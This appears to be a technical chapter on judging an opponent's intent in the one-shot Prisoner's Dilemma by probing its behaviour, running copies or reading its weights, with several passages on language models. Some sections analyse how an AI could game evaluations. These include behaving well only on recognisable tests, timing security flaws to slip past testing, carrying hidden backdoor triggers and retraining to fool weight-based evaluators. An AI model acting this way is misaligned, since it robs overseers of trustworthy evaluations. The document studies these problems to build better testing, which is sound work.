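The head-to-head tests above used small networks, so their results may not hold for language models. The size calculation, however, is easy to extend. If an evaluator took a model's 7 billion weights as a flattened list and had 256 units in its first layer, that layer alone would need about 1.8 trillion weights. Storing them would take about 7 terabytes, and the evaluator would have to learn them from a few thousand example models at best.

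Probing a language model takes more computation per assessment than reading its weights, but the evaluator has far fewer weights of its own to learn. Suppose an assessor sends 200 prompts of 100 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). At about 7 billion multiplications per token, this takes about 140 trillion multiplications, roughly 80 times as many as the weight reader's first layer would need. But if the assessor records only the probabilities of cooperating and defecting after each prompt, the evaluator receives 400 numbers regardless of the model's size, and its first layer needs about 100,000 weights.

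Restricting the answers to the two moves also makes the outputs of different language models comparable. *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* notes that probing requires every network's outputs to have the same meaning, and language models with different vocabularies do not satisfy this. The restriction also keeps the output small. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 200 full probability distributions would contain 20 million numbers.

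Learning good prompts is harder than running them. Gradient descent can't adjust text in small steps because text consists of discrete tokens, so the paper suggests that text probes may need a generator already trained on language. It also says that learning probes takes about as much computation as training the networks being probed, because gradients must pass through several of those networks in each batch. An assessor can avoid this computation by using prompts written by hand.

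Herrmann and colleagues suggest policy gradient methods for models that cannot be differentiated or would take too much computation to differentiate. The prober would sample different questions and raise the probability of those that led to good predictions, using only the model's answers.

Weight reading is most practical when the opponents are fine-tuned versions of one known model, because the examples are easier to produce and all the networks share a starting point. Goel and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a comparison in this setting. Their add-on, which requires access to the model's weights, was far better than ordinary questions at naming hidden topics, but questions that happened to include the secret code would have revealed the topic immediately.

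## Opponents that behave differently away from the probes

Unlike the networks in those comparisons, an opponent in a game, or its owner, often has something to gain by misleading an evaluator. Suppose an assessor sends an opponent three probes before a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and the opponent can tell all three from the real game. The opponent's policy is then a table of four answers, one for each probe and one for the real game. Each answer is "cooperate" or "defect", so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible tables. The assessor sees only the three probe answers, which can form 2³ = 8 fingerprints, and follows a rule that assigns a move to each fingerprint.

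An obvious rule is to cooperate only if all three answers are "cooperate". With the payoffs used earlier, the opponent then earns the following.

| Answers to the probes | Answer to the real input | Assessor's move | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| All "cooperate" | Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 |
| All "cooperate" | Defect | Cooperate | 3 |
| At least one "defect" | Cooperate | Defect | −1 |
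| At least one "defect" | Defect | Defect | 0 |

The opponent does best by cooperating on every probe and defecting in the game. A different rule would not help the assessor. If the rule rewards another fingerprint, the opponent gives that one, and if it rewards none, the opponent still defects because 0 is better than −1. Since the opponent's best table ends in "defect" under every rule, the assessor expects −1 from cooperating and 0 from defecting, so it should ignore the probes and defect. Even two hundred probes would not change this, because the opponent needs only one answer that the assessor has not checked.

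### Undetectable deviations

Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this result in their model of programs that receive signals about each other. A player has undetectable deviations if, for any program it might submit, any signal about the other player that it might receive, and any move, there is a replacement program such that:

- the other player receives the same signal about the replacement as about the original;
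- the replacement, given the signal about the other player, makes the chosen move.

In the toy case, the opponent meets this condition by rewriting the fourth entry of its table. The assessor also meets it, because the opponent receives no information about the assessor.

The theorem concerns pure equilibria, in which neither player picks its program at random. If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of the pure equilibria of the program game are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game.

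Take a pure equilibrium of the program game in which the players' programs play a₁ and a₂. Suppose player 1 would earn more against a₂ with some other move x. Then player 1 can submit a replacement that plays x and gives player 2 the same signal as before, so player 2's program still plays a₂. Player 1's own signal is also unchanged, because it depends only on player 2's program. Player 1 therefore gains by switching, which cannot happen in an equilibrium. So a₁ is a best reply to a₂, and the same argument with the players swapped makes a₂ a best reply to a₁.

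Conversely, if each player submits a program that ignores its signal and always plays its move from a pure Nash equilibrium of the original game, a player that switches programs can change only its own move. Because the original moves form a Nash equilibrium, that change cannot raise its payoff.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. The first half of the proof treats each player separately, so one player with undetectable deviations is enough to prevent cooperation. If that player is the opponent, it defects in every pure equilibrium, and the assessor then earns more by defecting too. This holds even if the opponent has the assessor's weights.

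Duclaux and colleagues give black-box testing as an example. If an opponent sees only a player's answers to a set of test inputs, the player can change its behavior on every other input without being detected. Tests therefore deter opportunism only when they look like the real game.

The condition also implies that every signal must fit at least as many programs as there are moves, so the number of signals times the number of moves cannot exceed the number of programs. The toy case just satisfies this, with 8 fingerprints, 2 moves and 16 tables. If the assessor could add the real input as a fourth probe, there would be 16 fingerprints, one for each table, and the opponent could not deviate without changing its fingerprint. Limiting what the opponent can compute has a similar effect. A linear policy with four inputs has four weights, and its numerical outputs on four suitable probes determine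 them all, so it cannot change any other answer without changing one of those four. A policy with 70,000 weights and 200 probed inputs usually has far more freedom to change its other answers while keeping the probed ones the same. Between these extremes the effect is gradual. In the same paper's experiments, more informative signals generally allowed more cooperation.

### Probes that pass for the real game

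Now suppose the assessor sends a single probe that the opponent cannot tell from the real input, and cooperates only if the answer is "cooperate". The opponent defects on a share q of inputs of this kind. It passes the test with probability 1 − q, and it also cooperates in the real game with probability 1 − q. In these payoffs the other player's cooperation is worth 3 and a player's own cooperation costs 1, so the opponent expects

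3(1 − q) − (1 − q) = 2(1 − q).

The opponent earns 2 on average if it never defects, 1 if it defects half the time, and 0 if it always defects. It therefore does best by never defecting, and the assessor then earns 2 as well. If the opponent must pass several such probes, occasional defection lowers its payoff more. An opponent that defects on 10% of inputs earns 1.8 against one probe and about 0.15 against ten.

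The calculation assumes that the assessor will stick to its rule and that the opponent, or whoever trained it, knows the rule. It also depends on how much the opponent values passing. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) covers the easiest case, in which a tester deploys an agent only if it behaves well in simulations that the agent cannot distinguish from reality. An agent that prefers good behavior once deployed behaves well every time. The opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma is harder to deal with because it would rather defect in the real game, but mutual cooperation is still worth 2 to it, while failing the test leaves it with at most 0.

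Some agents benefit from passing a test only if they can misbehave afterwards. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding assistant that a company runs on 1,000 tests and then uses 10,000 times. The company deploys it only if it never inserts a security flaw during testing. If a malicious assistant inserted flaws at a fixed rate of 1%, a clean record would lower the probability that the assistant was malicious from 50% to less than 1 in 20,000. But an assistant that chooses its rate strategically, and gains no more from obeying than from never being deployed, does best with a rate of about 1 in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing every test, and if it passes it inserts about ten flaws. The tests catch it more often than not and limit the damage when they fail, but they do not remove the incentive to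 misbehave, as the single probe does in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies an agent that would rather not be deployed than behave well. It loses 1 by behaving well in the real task, gains R by behaving badly, and gets 0 if the tester rejects it. If the tester requires good behavior in one test, and the agent behaves well with probability g in both the test and the real task, it earns g(R(1 − g) − g) on average. For R = 1 its best choice is g = 1/4, so it fails the test three times out of four. If it must pass ten tests, its best choice rises to about g = 0.45, and it passes all ten only about 0.04% of the time. More tests therefore reject nearly all agents of this type and improve the behavior of those that pass.

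### Clues about which run is real

It is hard to disguise a test perfectly as the real task, and the effect of an imperfect disguise depends on whether the clues appear in the test or in the real task. The 2025 paper by Kovařík and colleagues describes an agent that sometimes notices a clue that could occur only in one of the two, and otherwise learns nothing about which it is in. The same idea applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

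Suppose that the real game contains a sign that it is not a test with probability Q, and that no test contains one. The opponent defects when it sees the sign and cooperates otherwise, so it passes every probe, and sending more probes doesn't reduce Q. If the assessor cooperates, the opponent earns 3 − (1 − Q) = 2 + Q and the assessor earns 3(1 − Q) − 1 = 2 − 3Q. The assessor does better than under mutual defection only if Q is below 2/3.

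If instead the giveaways appear only in tests, extra probes help. Let T be the probability that the opponent recognizes any one test. An opponent that cooperates in recognized tests and defects everywhere else passes N probes with probability T^N, so it earns 3T^N on average, compared with 2 for always cooperating. (Defecting on only some of the ambiguous inputs never earns more than the better of these two strategies.) If T is 0.9, defecting earns 2.7 against one probe but only 1.97 against four, so four probes are enough to deter it. An assessor with a limited budget may therefore do better to remove giveaways from the real game than from its tests. It can restrict the real input to a form that the tests also use.

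Chen and colleagues show that a tester that commits to its policy in advance can identify misaligned agents almost perfectly by running enough tests, even when the agents receive information that partly reveals their position. The exception is a clue that can occur only in the real task, because an agent can behave well until it sees that clue.

Language models have some ability to tell when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for all six models studied, a simple classifier could use the model's internal activations to distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that a model may behave better because it notices a test, or worse because it expects a simulation to have no consequences. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on how much this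 recognition changes behavior as mixed, but an outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

### Defections that nobody planned

An opponent can also pass its tests by accident. A quirk of training may make it defect on a small share of inputs, and the probes may miss those inputs. If each random probe has probability ε of triggering a defection, m independent probes all miss with probability (1 − ε)^m. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives figures for triggers that cover 0.1% of inputs, and the table extends these to other numbers of probes.

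| Random probes | Chance of finding at least one defection |
|---|---|
| 200 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 2,996 | 95% |
| 4,606 | 99% |

Faccio and colleagues used 200 probes to predict returns, but an assessor using that many would miss this fault more than four times out of five. If the opponent cooperates on all 200, the assessor can conclude with 95% confidence only that it defects on less than about 1.5% of such inputs.

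Missing a fault this rare does little harm if the real input comes from the same distribution as the probes. A 0.1% chance of defection lowers the assessor's expected payoff from cooperating by 0.003. The risk comes from inputs that are rare among the probes but common in the game. Srivastava compares an opponent that is always safe with one that is unsafe only on triggers, and bounds how well any method can estimate the real risk from random probes. Suppose the real game always contains the trigger, but each of 200 probes has only a 0.1% chance of containing it. Then for at least one of the two opponents, any method's estimate of the probability of defection is wrong by at least 0.2 on average. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that testers have rarely tried in snow and that someone then buys in a region where it snows all winter.

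Selection can turn probes' accidental misses into systematic ones. Kovařík and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment with digital organisms in which researchers wanted to avoid high replication rates and checked the rates during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate quickly in all the other episodes. Developers who keep whichever policies pass a well-known set of probes apply the same kind of pressure. An assessor that relies on those probes may then face opponents that cooperate on them and defect elsewhere, even if no one intended to deceive it.

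### Choosing probes that are harder to evade

Several remedies are available, and they address different problems.

| Remedy | What it guards against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the probes secret | An opponent trained on the list | The opponent recognizes the real game instead |
| Draw probes at random from realistic inputs | Tests that look artificial | Defections too rare to sample |
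| Choose each probe from earlier answers | Queries wasted on histories that cannot occur | Triggers with no pattern to follow |
| Run a private copy on the real input | Wrong guesses about unprobed inputs | Random moves, or an input the assessor cannot reproduce |

Keeping probes secret matters most for language models, which train on much of the internet and may have seen any published test. Secrecy would not help in the toy case, because the opponent can cooperate on everything except the real input without knowing the three probes in advance. The cars in the Volkswagen emissions scandal recognized the test and switched to low emissions while it lasted. According to the 2025 paper by Kovařík and colleagues, an HP firmware update made the company's printers reject other companies' ink cartridges, but only several months after installation. An assessor could find this kind of delayed behavior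 by changing the date in the opponent's input, if it thought to try.

An assessor can also randomize how many tests it runs. Chen and colleagues show that this works even on an agent that remembers its tests, because the agent cannot know whether the next task is real. However, the assessor must sometimes deploy the agent untested, which it would prefer not to do when the time comes, so the tests are useless unless it can commit to this in advance.

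Random probes should resemble real inputs, which rules out the learned probes that drifted into impossible positions. An assessor can use learned probes to choose what to test, then replace each with a realistic input that tests the same thing, though this may reduce accuracy.

Interactive probing has no general advantage against hidden triggers. Srivastava considers triggers scattered so that each new query, however the assessor chooses it, hits one with probability ε. With 200 queries and ε = 0.1%, even the best interactive strategy finds a trigger at most 20% of the time, about the same as random probing. Herrmann and colleagues found exponential savings for functions where earlier answers helped choose the next question. In a repeated game, the assessor can instead run the strategy it intends to play against a copy of the opponent, adding each reply to the history. If the opponent never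 randomizes, 20 queries cover every history that will occur in a 20-round game, as long as the assessor keeps to that strategy. The test does not show what the opponent would do if the assessor changed strategy partway through.

#### Running a copy on the real input

If the assessor runs a private copy of the opponent on exactly the real input, the opponent cannot deviate undetected on the one input that counts. In the toy case, the fourth entry loses its protection because it becomes a probe. This is the strongest remedy, but the copy and the original may act differently if the owner can add something to the real input that the assessor cannot predict, such as a message when the game begins.

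The copy must also be unable to tell that it is a copy. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) analyzes a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players watch a simulation of themselves before they move. If the simulated players see no simulation of their own, the real players know they are real, and mutual defection is still the only equilibrium outcome. Cooperation becomes possible when the simulations look the same as reality, for example because each contains further simulations.

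Randomness also limits probing, since a copy reveals the opponent's probability of cooperating but not its next random draw. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) shows how an opponent can use this. In one example, Alice decides whether to lend money to Bob's robot. If she lends and the robot cooperates, each side gains 20. If it defects, she loses 100 and Bob gains 100. Alice can pay 2 to analyze the robot first.

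If the analysis reveals the robot's exact move, there is an equilibrium in which Alice sometimes pays for the analysis, Bob sometimes uses a robot that defects, and both do better than with no loan. If it reveals only the robot's probability of cooperating, Bob can lower that probability to 100/120, about 83%, before Alice prefers to refuse. At that level her expected gain from lending is zero, so the analysis never earns back its cost. She stops paying for it, and the only equilibrium is for her to refuse the loan. The paper extends the negative result to every game in which the simulated player's move can depend on the simulator's.

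The same pressure exists in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An assessor that cooperates with an opponent whose probability of cooperation is p expects 3p − 1, which is more than the 0 from mutual defection whenever p is above 1/3. If it accepts every such opponent, opponents can cooperate barely more than a third of the time and earn almost 2.7, while the assessor earns almost nothing. An assessor that requires near-certain cooperation avoids this, but it will reject opponents that make occasional mistakes. In the 2024 paper's analysis, Alice cannot commit to such a strict rule, because she always chooses her best move once she has seen the result.

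### Looking for hidden behavior in the weights

An assessor that knows the real input in advance needs the weights only to run the network on that input. The problem is harder when many inputs are possible and the assessor wants to know whether the opponent would defect on any of them. The weights determine the answer, but there may be no practical way to work it out.

*Reluplex* (2017) reports that verifying even simple properties of neural networks is NP-complete. This means a computer can quickly check whether the opponent defects on a given input, but no known method quickly finds such an input in every case. The difficulty comes from the on-off states of the ReLU neurons. With those states fixed, the network is linear and standard methods can search it efficiently, but 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of states.

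Many of these combinations never need checking. Suppose the assessor wants proof that the two-neuron opponent that copies its last move, with incoming weights (1, −1) and outgoing weights (1, −1), cooperates for every input between 0.5 and 1. Throughout that range, the neuron with incoming weight 1 receives a positive number and is on, while the other receives a negative number and is off. This rules out three of the four combinations without a search. In the remaining one, the output equals the input, so it is at least 0.5 and the opponent always cooperates.

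The Reluplex algorithm extends the simplex method, a standard method for linear problems, by treating each ReLU as a constraint that it may break temporarily and repair later. If the repairs do not settle a neuron, the algorithm splits on it, guessing whether the neuron is on or off and backtracking if the guess leads to a contradiction. The 2017 paper used this approach to prove several properties of networks intended for use on board aircraft, each with 300 ReLU neurons. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adds that in many cases the algorithm does not have to split on neurons, which makes it efficient in practice despite its worst-case running time.

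That is enough for some small policies. A policy with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons has 128 neurons in total, and an assessor might be able to prove, for example, that it never defects after a history in which the assessor always cooperated. The assessor has to state the property precisely, and the proof covers only that property. An opponent with a recurrent memory needs a more complicated encoding, and a language model has far more neurons than the aircraft networks.

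*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a network can be deliberately built with hidden behavior that is infeasible to detect, even for someone who has all the weights.

This result does not cover hidden triggers that an attacker installs only through the labels of training examples, as in most published attacks on language models. Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that training that can teach a network to recognize such a trigger is also a way to learn the trigger. A defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can therefore repeat the training and reconstruct it. If the trigger is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker cannot install it this way either. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion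 parameters, Kaneko found no trigger that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

The need for labeled examples limits how an assessor can use this result. The examples must include inputs that trigger the hidden behavior, and an assessor that had such inputs would already know that the opponent sometimes defects. Kaneko notes that access to the weights does not supply these inputs, and that developers usually get them from adversarial testing or from analyzing an incident. The result is most useful to an assessor that has seen a related opponent defect and wants to know which other inputs would trigger the same behavior.

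Srivastava is more optimistic about access to a network's internals, but makes the strong assumption that the evaluator has a detector that reads the network and indicates, with known accuracy, whether an input has set off the hidden behavior. With such a detector, the number of samples needed does not depend on how rare the trigger is in tests. If the detector is right 95% of the time in both directions, about 12,200 real-world inputs are enough to estimate the risk to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. However, an assessor with real-world inputs could run the opponent on them and count the defections, and by the standard bound 185 inputs would be enough for the same precision. The advantage here comes from having real inputs, which a one-shot game does not provide in advance.

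Learned weight readers avoid the worst-case search because they estimate instead of proving. Their errors matter more when hidden behavior is rare. The language model that Kabra and colleagues tested caught 94% of standard triggers but also flagged 20% of clean networks. At those rates, if 1 opponent in 100 had a hidden trigger, fewer than 5% of the flagged opponents would have one. An assessor that defected against every flagged opponent would lose the gains from cooperating with a fifth of the honest ones.

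An owner that can test its network against the evaluator can also search the many sets of weights that produce the same behavior for one that the evaluator rates as cooperative. If the evaluator reads flattened weights, reordering the neurons might be enough. Reordering doesn't work against evaluators that ignore neuron order, but an owner can still retrain the network in ways that change its weights and keep the hidden defection. Kovařík and colleagues (2025) raise the same concern about interpretability tools, but note that these may be harder to deceive than ordinary behavioral tests.

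## Using the assessment to choose an action

With the payoffs used so far, an assessor that can predict its opponent does better by cooperating only if this raises the opponent's probability of cooperating by more than 1/3. That can happen only if the opponent learns something about the assessor.

Even a fairly inaccurate evaluator can produce a rise of that size. Suppose the assessor cooperates whenever its evaluator predicts cooperation, and the evaluator wrongly flags 20% of cooperators and misses 6% of defectors. Those were the error rates of the language model that Kabra and colleagues trained to spot hidden triggers. If the opponent cooperates instead of defecting, the assessor's probability of cooperating rises from 6% to 80%, and the opponent's expected payoff rises from 0.18 to 1.4. The incentive disappears if the opponent can get a good rating another way, for instance by defecting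 only in situations the probes don't cover.

The harder problem is that the opponent may be predicting the assessor at the same time. If each program runs a copy of the other before choosing a move, the copies keep running further copies and neither program ever returns a move. Critch's FairBot avoids this because a finite proof can establish what both programs will do. But searching for such proofs is impractical, as Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge, and they determined their programs' moves by proving theorems about the programs instead of running them.

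### Answering without looking

In 2019, Oesterheld proposed a simpler solution, a program called εGroundedFairBot. As Hutter describes it, the program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it predicts how the opponent will act against it and does the same.

When two copies of the program play each other with ε = 0.05, player 1's program cooperates immediately 5% of the time. Otherwise it runs player 2's program, which follows the same rule and may run player 1's program again. The chain stops when a program cooperates immediately. Each earlier program copies the move of the program it ran, so both players always cooperate. A chain contains 1/ε = 20 programs on average. More than half of all chains stop within 14 programs, and about 0.6% go past 100. Each player runs its own chain, so one game takes about 40 program runs on average.

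An opponent that always defects gets cooperation only in the 5% of cases where the program does not look, so it earns 3ε = 0.15. By cooperating it would have earned 2. More generally, an opponent that cooperates with probability p against this program earns

3(ε + (1 − ε)p) − p = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p.

The expected payoff rises with p when ε is below 2/3, so always cooperating is the best reply. At 2/3, every p earns 2 and cooperation is still an equilibrium. Above 2/3, the program cooperates so often without checking the opponent that defecting earns more. The calculation assumes that the copy of the opponent behaves like the original.

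#### What happens when predictions are imperfect

Hutter generalizes the program to four numbers per player: the probability ℓ of looking, the probability c of cooperating without looking, and the probabilities r and s of cooperating after predicting cooperation and defection. If the players cooperate with overall probabilities a and b, then

a = (1 − ℓ)c + ℓ[rb + s(1 − b)],

and b satisfies the same equation with the other player's numbers. As long as both players sometimes answer without looking, these two linear equations have one solution, so nobody has to run the chain to find it. Hutter limits ℓ to 0.999.

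Prediction errors reduce cooperation. Suppose two copies of εGroundedFairBot play each other, and each misreads a predicted cooperation as a defection 1% of the time. Then r = 0.99, and each cooperates with probability a = ε / (1 − 0.99(1 − ε)).

| ε | Programs per chain, on average | A constant defector earns | Each copy cooperates, given 1% misreadings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.003 | 9% |
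| 0.05 | 20 | 0.15 | 84% |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.90 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.50 | 99% |

With perfect predictions, a smaller ε gives defectors less, and the only drawback is more computation. With imperfect predictions, a small ε produces long chains of predictions, and one error anywhere in a chain turns every later answer into a defection. An assessor that relies on a learned evaluator should therefore use a larger ε than one that runs an exact copy, by an amount that depends on the opponents it expects. At this error rate, ε = 0.3 does better than ε = 0.05 if about half or more of the opponents are copies of the program and the rest always defect.

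Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, regard programs that run their opponents as more practical than those that search for proofs. Simulating programs are also less brittle than the copy-only program, because they respond the same way to opponents that behave the same. The paper generalizes Oesterheld's design to reach many more equilibria. It also proves that simulation cannot produce every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows unless the programs share a source of random numbers.

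#### Whether agents learn to do this

Hutter had two agents repeatedly play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and learn the four numbers through a small update after each game. Mutual cooperation gave each agent a payoff of 30, and mutual defection gave each 10. Agents that simply followed the gradient of their own payoff learned to defect, even though their available policies included one very close to εGroundedFairBot.

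Even when the agents started near that policy, cooperation began to decay after a few hundred updates. Against an opponent that is almost εGroundedFairBot, a player does slightly better by cooperating unconditionally than by looking, since looking occasionally sets off a chain of retaliation. Each player therefore looks less and less, and once a player has mostly stopped looking, its opponent gains by defecting.

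Agents that used LOLA, the rule that accounts for the other player's next update, kept cooperating for all 1,000 updates. When they started from random policies, they reached average payoffs of about 29. Their final policies differed from εGroundedFairBot and from each other. One agent often defected when it answered without looking, and the other sometimes forgave a predicted defection.

The same approach was less reliable in the game of chicken, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for each player. An agent could steer its opponent into giving way, but when both agents tried this, they sometimes both defected. Predicting an opponent can therefore help an agent commit to a threat as well as to cooperation.

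### Training against an opponent that probes

Probing can also help train the agent being assessed. *Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) trains an agent against an opponent that probes it, called the detective. The detective learns to earn as much as possible for itself given what it finds out about the agent. The agent learns to do well against the detective, so it has a reason to adopt a policy that a self-interested assessor would want to cooperate with.

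In the more complex of the two test games, the detective probes the agent by simulating what happens next. Before each move, it imagines taking each available action and then moving at random, and uses the agent's policy to supply the replies. It runs 16 such continuations of four steps and estimates its own return after each action. The list of estimates serves as a fingerprint, which the detective recomputes in every situation it reaches. Because the continuations start from the current state of the game, the probes are situations that could occur in play.

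The agent's training has to account for the fact that its policy affects the detective's moves. If R is the agent's return from a game, the update to its weights θ follows the average of

R · Σₜ [∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) + ∇ log δ(bₜ | π, sₜ)],

where π is the agent's policy, δ is the detective's policy, aₜ and bₜ are their moves in state sₜ, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. The first term is the usual one in reinforcement learning and makes moves that led to high returns more likely. The second changes the agent's policy so that the detective, having probed it, becomes more likely to make moves that benefit the agent. Ordinary training leaves this term out, which is one reason it tends to end in mutual defection.

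#### Results in two games

The first game was a six-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which the agent saw only the previous round, so its policy consisted of five probabilities. The detective was a search program that tried all its possible moves against replies sampled from the agent. The agent learned tit-for-tat.

This result also depended on training the agent against a copy of itself. Aghajohari and colleagues prove that, in symmetric games, this is equivalent to having the two copies share their rewards. Without this step, the agent learned to defect in the first round and copy the other player from then on. Such a policy can still induce a rational opponent, such as the detective, to cooperate, but two agents that both use it defect in every round.

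The second game was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a 3 × 3 grid for 50 steps collecting coins, each belonging to one of them. A player defects by taking the other's coin. Aghajohari and colleagues compared their agents with agents trained by POLA, the version of LOLA that Zhao and colleagues designed to depend on policies instead of weights.

| | Best Response Shaping | POLA |
|---|---|---|
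| Does a strong search program fully cooperate with it? | Yes | No |
| Average return against itself (full cooperation gives 0.34) | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Average return against a constant defector (never retaliating gives −0.31) | −0.11 | −0.03 |
| Cooperates at the start of a game | 99.6% | 56% |
| Cooperates just after the other player defected against its cooperation | 16% | 69% |

The last two rows come from games between the two kinds of agent. The search program approximates the best possible reply, and it earned more by defecting against POLA agents than it would have by cooperating throughout. POLA agents did better against a constant defector, but in the games between the two kinds they usually did not retaliate after an unprovoked defection. This is based on only 72 cases, compared with 950 for the other agents, because the agents trained against the detective rarely defected first.

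The detective trained on earlier versions of the agent, with a little noise added to their weights, and was discarded after training, so these results do not show that a detective could assess an unfamiliar opponent. Aghajohari and colleagues note that more complex games may require a more varied set of training agents, and that the method does not extend easily to more than two players. Training took 48 hours on a high-end graphics processor, even for a game played on nine squares.

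#### Shaping an opponent without assessing it directly

If an opponent keeps learning, an agent can influence it just by playing, without probing it or reading its weights. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested this in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* with language models of about 2 billion parameters. One model updated its weights after each 20-round game. The other, the shaper, updated only after five games in a row, and its prompt included a running count of how often each outcome had occurred. The shaper could therefore learn how its moves in one game changed its partner's behavior in later ones.

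When both models were ordinary learners, they settled into mutual defection in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas a shaper led its partner into an exploitable pattern of play. In a cooperative version of the game, a shaper raised the total payoff. An assessor cannot shape its opponent in a one-shot game, but a shaper could influence an assessor that keeps learning from its games.

### Responding to an opponent's weights

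An agent that reads its opponent's weights can make its behavior depend directly on them. The one-parameter model by Todorov and colleagues, introduced earlier, shows how strong that dependence has to be. In its exact form, player 1 cooperates with probability p₁ = σ(θ₁ + γθ₂), where θ₁ and θ₂ are the players' parameters, γ is the coupling, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped function. Player 2 does the same with the parameters swapped.

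With the payoffs used here, player 1's expected payoff is 3p₂ − p₁. The slope of σ at any point is p(1 − p). If player 1 raises its parameter slightly, its payoff therefore changes at the rate

3γ · p₂(1 − p₂) − p₁(1 − p₁).

When both parameters are zero, both players cooperate half the time and the rate is (3γ − 1)/4, which gives the threshold of 1/3 mentioned earlier. Todorov and colleagues also give a formula for any symmetric game with two actions:

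γ* = (T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S).

R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating against a defector. With the payoffs here, the formula gives (3 + 0 − 2 + 1) / (2 + 3 − 0 + 1) = 2/6, or 1/3. In simulations of four games, the coupling at which learners switched from defection to cooperation closely matched the formula.

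#### Why learning to cooperate is not enough

A γ above the threshold does not guarantee that the players end up in an equilibrium. Suppose γ = 0.5, which is above the threshold of 1/3, and each parameter must stay between −5 and 5. If both parameters drift to 5, both players cooperate almost always and earn about 2 each. But player 1 could earn about 2.7 by switching its parameter to −5, because it would cooperate only 8% of the time while player 2 would still cooperate 92% of the time. At γ = 1, the same switch would leave both players cooperating half the time, and player 1 would earn only 1.

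The reason is that σ flattens out when player 2 is almost certain to cooperate, so a change in player 1's parameter has little effect on player 2's probability of cooperating. Todorov and colleagues propose a test that catches this by fixing one player at the candidate endpoint and calculating the other's payoff over its whole range of parameters. With payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating against a defector, mutual cooperation passed the test at a coupling of 1.5. At 0.7 it failed because a player could gain about 1 by switching, even though 0.7 is above the learning threshold of 3/7 for those payoffs.

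An assessor therefore has to react slightly to small differences in an opponent's weights and strongly when the opponent changes by a large amount.

#### Cold starts

Todorov and colleagues also replaced the fixed formula with a small neural network that takes both parameters and outputs a probability of cooperating. When that probability is near one half, the coupling is the network's sensitivity to the other player's parameter divided by its sensitivity to the player's own. The unreliable learning from scratch mentioned earlier started with both sensitivities at zero. Players that started with a ratio of 1.5 and learned the network along with their parameters reached high total payoffs.

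A likely explanation is that a player's sensitivity to its opponent affects only its own moves. The benefit comes later, when the opponent learns that cooperation now brings a higher return and adjusts. Ordinary gradient ascent ignores that later step, just as it did for Hutter's agents. If so, weight reading also needs either a starting point that already responds to opponents or a learning rule that anticipates their updates.

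The model assumes that each player sees the other's parameter exactly, and that the parameter has the same meaning for both. With real networks, an evaluator has to extract such a quantity from thousands or billions of weights, and its errors would weaken the coupling.

### Behavior and source text compared

Duclaux and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of the two kinds of information in a game. They wrote eight short programs for the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, including one that always cooperates, one that always defects, a version of Critch's FairBot, and one that copies how its opponent treats an unconditional cooperator. Each player submits one of the eight. The other player then receives a signal of eight probabilities, one for each program the first might have submitted.

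The probabilities depend on how far each program is from the one actually submitted. A program at distance d gets a probability proportional to exp(−d/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. If T is close to 0, all the probability goes to the right program. If T is very large, the eight probabilities are equal and the signal contains no information. The two kinds of signal differ only in how they measure distance:

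- The behavioral distance is the number of the eight programs against which the two programs make different moves.
- The text distance compares the programs' source code, laid out as a tree of its parts. It is the smallest number of parts one must insert, delete or relabel to turn one tree into the other, divided by the size of the larger tree.

A program that receives the signal works out what it would do if it were certain of facing each of the eight possible opponents. It cooperates if the opponents it would cooperate with have a combined probability of at least α, which Duclaux and colleagues call caution.

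Suppose both players submit FairBot and the signal is behavioral with T = 1. The signal assigns 67% probability to FairBot and 9% to each of the three other programs at distance 2 from it. If the opponent were known with certainty, FairBot would cooperate with itself, with one of those three, and with the unconditional cooperator, which gets less than 1%. The probabilities of these programs add up to about 77%, so FairBot cooperates at a caution of 0.7 but defects at 0.8, even though its opponent is another FairBot.

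#### How much information cooperation requires

The same temperature does not give the same amount of information for both distances, so Duclaux and colleagues put the signals on a common scale. Let B be the opponent's program, drawn at random from the eight, and S a program drawn from the signal's probabilities. The transparency level is

t = I(B; S) / H(B).

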